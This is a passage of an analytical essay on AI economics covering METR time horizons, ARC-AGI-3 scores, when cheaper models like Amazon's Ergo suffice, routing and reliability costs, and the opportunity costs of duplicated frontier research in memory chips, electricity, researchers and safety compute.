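METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

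A model with a two-hour horizon can be reliable at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Result published | Model | 50% time horizon |
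|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The first figure comes from Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It used new, harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon.

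The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons' actual lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

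The measure also favours work at which models have improved fastest. Computers can check code and mathematical answers automatically, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score but remain weaker at them, and that horizons on everyday work inside AI companies are much shorter.

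### How much of the gain comes from compute?

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. If horizons grow tenfold while compute grows fourfold, horizons are proportional to compute raised to the power ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7. Doubling compute would then more than triple the horizon, which would mean increasing returns to compute.

But this calculation attributes to compute the gains from everything else that improved at the same time. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that better methods had the same effect as another threefold increase in compute each year. On that basis, effective compute grew about twelvefold and the exponent falls to about 0.9, so horizons grew nearly in proportion to effective compute. Epoch's estimate is from before 2025 and covers ordinary training, so it may understate the contribution of newer methods. Nobody has published a reliable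 estimate of how much of METR's trend came from compute and how much from methods.

AI now helps develop better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. That help requires compute, but it can lead a developer to better methods without making its next model larger. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

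Some of the recent growth may also be temporary. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If reinforcement learning is 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it is half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. METR's results still showed horizons growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

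### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

Progress on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The test puts a model into simple puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

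Models did much better when the setup let them keep more of their earlier work. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these changes on GPT-5.6, with no further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for the newer model:

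| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the adapted setup raised the score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. More reasoning per move also lowered the total cost because the model needed fewer moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with an adapted setup.

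Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. That was higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup, but Tufa Labs built its system for one kind of puzzle, while Astra is a general model. The two may also have faced different puzzles.

The setup can't explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Better training probably accounts for much of that. But without knowing each model's training compute, we can't tell from the scores whether developers used more compute or used it better. Although the scores are good evidence that newer models can do something older ones couldn't, they are weak evidence that size was the reason.

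### What is a new level of ability worth?

Suppose each tenfold increase in training cost halves a model's rate of mistakes, and customers want it to do a job of 200 steps in which any mistake is fatal:

| Training cost | Mistakes per step | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 13% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 37% |
| $10 billion | 0.25% | 61% |
| $100 billion | 0.125% | 78% |

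Raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion adds 23 percentage points for an extra $900 million. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion adds 24 points but costs an extra $9 billion, so each extra dollar adds about a tenth as much. By this measure, returns to compute are shrinking quickly.

Customers may value the steps differently. If they hand over the job only when the model is more likely to succeed than fail, the $1 billion model is worth nothing to them and the $10 billion model opens a new market. The extra $9 billion is well spent if that market is worth $50 billion, but wasted if it is worth $5 billion, even though the larger model can do something that no smaller one can.

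The first developer to reach that level opens the market. A second developer that spends another $10 billion to reach it may lower the price or offer a useful alternative, but it doesn't create the same $50 billion again.

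## When is a smaller or cheaper model good enough?

Many customers never need the newest models' abilities. On some tasks, a cheap model's work is about as good as the best model's. On others, both usually succeed but the cheap one fails more often, so the choice depends on how serious a failure would be. Some projects need the strongest models.

One cheap model can fall into all three cases. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and for agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). It is cheap to run but it isn't small. As Gillin reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026), it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time. Amazon (2026) compared it with 12 other models, including two of Anthropic's:

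| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

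On GDPval-AA, all 13 models scored between 79 and 91. Muse Spark Open scored 86.3 on that test but 1.2 on Ultra Long Horizon. Similar scores can mean that quality has levelled off, or only that the test can't detect the remaining differences. A customer can't reliably choose a model by the type of work, since Ergo matches Opus 5.5 on one coding test but scores half as high as Opus 5.5 on another.

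Amazon ran many of these tests itself and wants customers to use Ergo, so the close results deserve some suspicion. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the wide gaps.

### What does a solved task cost?

Ergo solved 65.4% of Amazon's software tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per attempt. Amazon says this is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That implies Opus costs about $14.10 per attempt. Dividing by the success rates gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, so Opus still costs nearly eight times as much. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight, costs $2.70 per solved task.

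This comparison treats a failed attempt as costing only the attempt. Usually somebody also has to find the mistake and do the task another way. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and causes a loss of F when it fails, the expected cost per task is

c + (1 − p)F.

| Cost of each failure | Ergo, per task | Opus 5.5, per task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.41 | $14.10 |
| $20 | $8.33 | $17.04 |
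| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 |
| $200 | $70.61 | $43.50 |

The two models cost the same overall when a failure costs about $64, or 38 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Ergo is cheaper if failures cost less than that, but a bug that reaches customers could easily cost more.

A company can also try Ergo first and use Opus only on the tasks that Ergo fails. That costs $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or $6.29 per task, and should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. It saves $7.81 per task, provided the company can tell cheaply which attempts failed. Automatic tests can often do this for software. If a person has to spend 20 minutes checking each result, and wouldn't have checked Opus's work as carefully, the cost of their time cancels the saving.

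### Sending easy requests to cheap models

Routing means choosing a model for a request before any model has tried it. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose combining many models this way in *Beyond Monoliths*. Separate "judge" models assess what each model does well, and a router uses those assessments, along with price and speed, to pick a model for each request. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that using a frontier model for basic arithmetic wastes money, time and electricity. It is a position paper, and most of its authors work at Martian, a company that develops routing, so it is better read as a case for the idea than as a test of it.

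If a router sends 70% of requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, the total bill falls by 63%, before paying for the router. But suppose that on 5% of the requests it receives, the cheaper model fails where the expensive one would have answered correctly. Routing then causes 3.5% of all requests to fail, and the company breaks even if each of those failures costs 18 times as much as one answer from the expensive model (0.63 / 0.035). If that answer costs a cent, the break-even cost is only 18 cents per failure, so routing may lose money despite the large percentage saving. For a $14 software task, the break-even cost is about $250 per failure.

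In a small test described in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien ran one podcast transcript through the same agent twice, once with Ergo and once with Opus 5.5, to produce a title, a summary and links for the episode's page. The run cost between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus. Both models chose the same title and identified the same five people, but Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo 20. Opus also asked whether to leave out a personal topic, which Ergo included without asking. Ergo did better on one point because it opened the linked pages and found that a startup's team was moving to another company.

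Ergo was cheaper per link, but the total saving was less than 85 cents, and Bien thought Opus was worth its higher price. Even a threefold or fivefold difference in price can matter little when the task is cheap and a person reads the result, though one run isn't enough to establish which model is generally better at this work.

Small models also vary a lot. Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, had 20 models run competing shops in a simulation. In each of ten runs, the models spent six rounds bidding for a limited supply of goods, setting prices and writing slogans to attract buyers.

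| Model | Size | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 36,589 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 7,619 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion parameters | 7,565 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 616 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 0 |

Phi-4 earned about as much as GPT-4o, and 12 times as much as a model with nearly 50 times as many parameters. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid. A company choosing a small model by size alone could have picked either Phi-4 or Qwen3.

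All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The shops also competed for the same goods and buyers, so part of Gemini's profit came at the other models' expense. A shop might need the best model to beat rivals that already have it, even though a simpler model would run the shop well enough. Business stealing can therefore occur among AI developers' customers as well as among the developers themselves.

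### What American companies use Chinese models for

Companies' own choices are evidence too, because they have to live with the results. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) names cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons for adoption. It also found that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. (Amazon released Ergo 11 days later.)

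The three companies in the investigation were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The same article says DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

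Airbnb and DoorDash can afford closed models but chose Chinese open-weight models for work that reaches customers every day, which suggests that those models were good enough for it. But the committees wanted to warn companies about security, not measure how good the models were, and three companies are too few to show how common this use is. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash paid the Chinese developers anything, so figures for spending on AI understate how much open-weight models are used.

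Switching models can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system would take six months. Such delays keep some companies on expensive models, and they may also lead a company that has built around a cheap model to keep it after a better one appears.

### When a model has to be right every time

At Airbnb's volume, a model that fails one percentage point more often would get 800 more exchanges wrong each day. Testing a model only once on each question can miss such a difference.

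*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets, each with one original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

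C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. One mistake in six lowers this to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the set. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the cheaper models did much worse:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
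| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

Astra's result is better than its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would suggest. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It fails repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the rest. This consistency is good for long jobs made up of steps it can do, but it means that retrying hardly helps. Luna gains more than 10 points from three extra tries, but only if someone can tell which answer is right.

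A more expensive model isn't always more reliable. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly above the 80.5% of its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, but the difference is within the margin of error. Customers can also sometimes use more reasoning instead of buying a stronger model. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Carbon's consistency rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort. On questions about images, it rose only from 67% to 70%, and visual mistakes accounted for about 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

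These scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so a business that replaces a person with a model may not need accuracy close to 100%. It does need a way to catch the model's mistakes, which may be ones its staff wouldn't think to look for.

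### Projects that only the strongest models complete

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The projects included architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The typical project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

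In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least a fifth of the projects were therefore ones that Fable completed and Opus didn't.

Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus, but the difference is small next to the value of the work. If a client tries a model first and hires a professional only when it fails, an attempt at an average project is worth 41.3% of $633, or $261, with Fable and about $133 with Opus. The extra $128 would pay for 3.2 million of Fable's output tokens. Models probably complete cheaper projects more often, so the real difference in value may be smaller. At the same completion rates, it would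 be about $41 on a $200 project.

The client also has to check the work, and more than half of Fable's attempts still fail. Checking an architectural drawing may take an expert an hour. For projects like that, a weaker model can be worse than no model, because its occasional successes save less time than the client spends inspecting its failures.

Cheap models soon become able to do work that was once beyond them. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of the previous generation's closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). A customer who can wait some months may get the same work done for a fraction of the price. Much of the benefit of using the strongest model is therefore getting the work done sooner, which is worth a lot to a company with a deadline or a fast rival but very little to one updating an archive.

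### When the model isn't what holds the work back

A much better model may change little if the rest of the work stays the same. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

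One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users. If AI makes a share s of the work 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. With that share, a model that doubled coding speed again would raise releases by only another 9%, and one that wrote code instantly would bring them to only 56% above the level without AI. The real share is unknown, and 180% is the top of the range, so these figures only illustrate the limit. Stronger models could raise that limit by helping with review and testing.

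The downloads also suggest that producing software faster doesn't benefit users much if they have no more time or need for new software. A company with such users might gain more from hiring another reviewer or dropping a project nobody wants than from paying for a better model.

### Who pays for a cheap model's abilities?

A cheap model's price can exclude much of the cost of the research that made its abilities possible. Airbnb pays to run Qwen but pays nothing towards the research behind it. The House committees concluded from their investigation that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

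Even when a cheap model handles a task well, the expensive models weren't necessarily a waste, because without them the cheap model might have been worse or arrived later. Customers who wait for cheap versions save money only if somebody else keeps paying for the expensive ones. As more customers wait, there is less revenue to fund the next expensive model.

This is a reason to build strong models, but a weaker reason to build five at once. A developer of cheap models can distil a single strong model, and distilling a second model of similar ability may add little.

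## What else could the chips, money and people do?

If the frontier developers stopped repeating one another's research, some chips, electricity, people and money would be free for other uses. The benefit would depend on what those uses were. A memory maker that loses an AI order can sell to a phone company, but a shareholder who receives a bigger dividend may spend none of it on science.

### Memory chips

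AI chips need a lot of memory, which comes from the same few manufacturers that supply phones and PCs. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, describes the December forecast of IDC, a market research firm. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage). IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main reason for the declines it expects:

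| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

(IDC's growth rates imply the 2025 figure for PCs and the average prices for 2025 and 2026.)

The average phone price rises 50% in two years. IDC expects the major brands to raise prices by 10% to 30%, and the rest of the increase comes largely from cheap phones disappearing. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the smaller share of cheap phones in 2027 would lift the average from $455 to about $585 even if every model kept its price. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, because some phones leave the cheap group only when their own price goes up.

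People who can afford only a cheap phone probably lose the most. IDC's August forecast, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), put the rise in memory costs at over 300% in a year. Makers of cheap phones had margins too thin to absorb the increase. They shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and shipments in that group fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. The size of the fall in total smartphone shipments is less certain than the direction. Since the spring, IDC has changed its forecast for 2026 from a 13.9% fall to 16.7% and then to 14%.

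Duplicated frontier research accounts for only a small part of this. Pooling would have freed 3% to 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, on the rough estimates used earlier. If memory use is proportional to compute and AI takes half of all memory, that is 1.5% to 4% of the world's memory. Phone makers and other buyers share the other half, so their supply would grow by 3% to 8%. Prices could fall by more than that, because buyers who need memory don't cut back much when it is expensive. But such a small increase in supply is unlikely to reverse a fourfold price rise.

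Phone buyers would also gain only from cancelled orders, because memory already attached to an AI chip can't go into a phone. Other AI companies might take over those orders. Manufacturers plan to expand in 2028, but they will probably supply AI and server customers first because those customers bring higher margins, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). IDC's analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand weakens, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?*.

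TechSpot also reports that some data centre operators have secured chips that they don't yet have the electricity to run. This is a clearer case of waste than duplicated research, because the memory in an idle chip helps neither AI users nor phone buyers.

### Electricity

New demand can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a utility supplies 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) at an average cost of 11 cents. If another billion costs 8 cents per kWh to supply, the average falls to 10.7 cents, because more customers share the cost of the existing lines and plants. If the extra billion costs 15 cents per kWh, the average rises to 11.4 cents.

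Data centres may have lowered American household electricity prices until recently, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), which covers 2015 to 2024. Companies may build data centres where they expect cheap power, so simply comparing states would be misleading. Watten and colleagues instead used the 1947 plan for interstate highways to estimate the effect of data centres. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and attract data centres, and the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once population and income are taken into account.

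Watten and colleagues conclude that data centres lowered household electricity prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. That figure applies an estimate from the whole decade, while their estimate for 2019–2024 alone implies a fall of about 3%. Their method relies on a highway plan that never changes, so it can't fully separate the effect of data centres from other lasting differences between states. When they looked only at year-to-year changes, they found no effect. The study is decent evidence against a large increase before 2025 and weaker evidence of a real decrease. The researchers also warn that shortages of generating equipment could reverse the result.

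That may already have happened in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a later year. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, shows the price rising from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year. It has since stayed between $325 and $334, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025.

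PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest capacity auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion over four auctions (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). These figures include data centres that don't exist yet and may never be built. In November, the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

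Capacity charges are only one part of the cost of power. The monitor attributes about $5 billion of PJM's $56.7 billion in total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 to data center load (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM more than the data centres. They estimate that errors in its planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy-market data based on its own version of that model, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Both explanations could be right, since a badly designed auction can turn a moderate rise in demand into a very large rise in price.

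The extra amount households pay is also larger than the loss to society. When the capacity price rises, households pay more to the owners of existing power plants, which is mostly a transfer of money. Society loses the resources used for extra plants, lines and fuel, and the benefit of any power that other customers have to do without. PJM's standard allows shortages on an average of 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. In a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the consultancy Synapse estimated that the average would be 0.59 days a year by 2030 with the growth PJM expects, but would stay below 0.1 with no new data centres.

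### What would a smaller build-out save?

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of 371 data centres announced in Texas, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh during the peak season, from May to October, or about $16 more a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest.

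The wholesale part doesn't grow in proportion to demand:

| Share of announced data centres built | Wholesale price increase per kWh |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 cents |
| 50% | 0.71 cents |
| 75% | 0.76 cents |
| 100% | 1.12 cents |

Cancelling the last quarter of the projects would remove about a third of the wholesale increase, but cancelling the next half would save households very little. A modest reduction can therefore lower prices a lot if the grid is close to its limit. The location of new power plants matters as much. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, the total increase would fall from 1.64 to 0.92 cents with no reduction in computing.

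Pooled research would free much less than a quarter of these projects' demand. Pooling might have freed 0.5 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those chips were as efficient as OpenAI's in 2025, they would use 0.5 to 1.3 gigawatts, at most about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The saving would be larger today, but still small beside the 38.9 gigawatts planned for Texas alone.

Data centres also compete for equipment and workers that other projects need. Watten and colleagues report a backlog of gas turbine orders and a limited supply of transformers. They leave open whether the grid can grow fast enough for data centres, electric cars and heat pumps at the same time. Data centres might also delay housing or hospitals by hiring the same electricians, but we can't tell from a shortage of electricians which projects would otherwise have gone ahead. The effect is plausible, but nobody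 seems to have a good estimate of its size.

### Researchers and their students

Companies were drawing AI researchers away from universities well before ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those figures are too old to show the effect of the present race, which has greatly raised pay for top researchers.

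A researcher who moves to a company still does research, often with far better equipment, but society loses their teaching and any findings the company keeps secret. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American and Canadian universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. This is some of the better evidence that hiring by AI companies harms people outside those companies, though it covers a period when the field was much smaller.

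If a pooled project needed fewer researchers, most of those it didn't hire probably wouldn't return to universities. They could join smaller AI companies or start their own, and many want to work with large models, which few universities can train.

In their position paper *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) argue that only a handful of private companies have the infrastructure for frontier models. The training records they cite support this. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024. A university group with eight similar chips would need about 440 years to do the same. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on a slower chip, or about 40 years for the same group.

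Academics can still do useful work on small models. In a 2024 paper, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a group with four chips could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 chips for three days. But universities mostly can't test whether a finding from a small model also holds for frontier models.

The freed chips would be enough to change that. Half a million H100-equivalents running for a year provide 4.4 billion chip-hours, enough for about 140 training runs like Llama 3.1's. But renting them at $2 an hour would cost $8.8 billion, roughly the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation. Without a public programme to pay for them, most would go to other companies, and universities would benefit only as far as the extra supply lowered rental prices.

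Lower prices would also encourage more use, which Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call a rebound effect. They give the example of reasoning models. If each token takes 90% less energy but a model produces ten times as many tokens, total energy use stays the same. The extra use may be valuable, but because of it, pooling might not reduce the total demand for chips or power at all.

### Safety and other neglected research

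Estimates of how much AI research goes to safety are old and depend on what counts as safety. Researchers at Georgetown University found that about 2% of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were on safety. A count of papers leaves out unpublished work at companies and is a poor measure of spending, since one frontier experiment can cost more than a thousand small academic ones.

Promises about compute are a poor guide too. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

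Even a small part of the savings from pooling could greatly increase the compute available for safety research. Suppose safety gets 2% of research compute and pooling saves 16% to 40% of the total. If a tenth of the savings went to safety, its share would rise to between 3.6% and 6% of the original total. Competition gives developers a reason not to do this voluntarily, because a safety method that everyone can use helps rivals as much as its inventor. Even with pooling, developers would still be tempted to use the saved compute for capabilities, so they would have to agree on how to use it.

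The same is true of work on crops or tropical diseases, whose users can't pay much. Better general models may help with both, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### Is AI spending crowding out public science?

In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $47 billion and the National Science Foundation about $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan 2026 capital spending of about 13 times the two budgets combined.

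The comparison is misleading because the agencies spend their budgets again every year, while the companies are buying equipment and buildings that last for years. Much of what the companies buy is for serving paying customers or for work other than frontier AI. The two agencies are also only part of public science, since the US government spends close to $200 billion a year on research and development, including defence.

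A fairer comparison would use the cost of research compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and at the end of 2025 it used about 28% of the five frontier developers' combined capacity. If the other four spend in proportion to their capacity, the five would spend about $175 billion. With half of that going to research, pooling would save 16% to 40% of $88 billion, or $14 billion to $35 billion a year. Even after these corrections, the saving equals a quarter to three-fifths of the two agencies' budgets.

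But that money belongs to companies and their investors. If they spent less on compute, they could pay dividends, buy back shares, borrow less or invest in something else. Governments would collect some of it in tax, but would still have to decide to spend it on science. There is no reason to expect a cut in AI spending to produce an equal increase in public research. A legislature could also increase science budgets without waiting for the companies to spend less.

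The chips, electricity and specialists would be available for other uses however the saved money was spent. Adding their value to the $14 billion to $35 billion would mostly be double counting, because that money is what the developers pay for them.

Memory chips are the best-documented opportunity cost, because the AI orders, higher prices and fewer phones are all visible in the market. The evidence on electricity is good where the grid is short of capacity, as in PJM, and mixed elsewhere. Universities have clearly lost researchers and lack compute, but it is uncertain how much science has been lost as a result. Any loss of housing or public research is still conjecture. Even the well-documented opportunity costs come mainly from the AI build-out as a whole, and ending duplicated frontier research would avoid only a small part of them.

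## Would pooled compute speed up research?

Developers that pooled their research wouldn't have to give up any chips. They could spend as much as before and try to progress faster, or spend less and try to keep the same pace.

### Why five times the inputs don't bring five times the speed

Economists often assume that research speed grows as inputs to the power λ:

speed = constant × inputs^λ.

The inputs are researchers and compute, and speed is the percentage by which methods improve in a year. Doubling the inputs doubles the speed if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

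Researchers working at the same time often try the same ideas, which economists call stepping on toes. Some steps also have to wait for others. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time. Both effects push λ below one.

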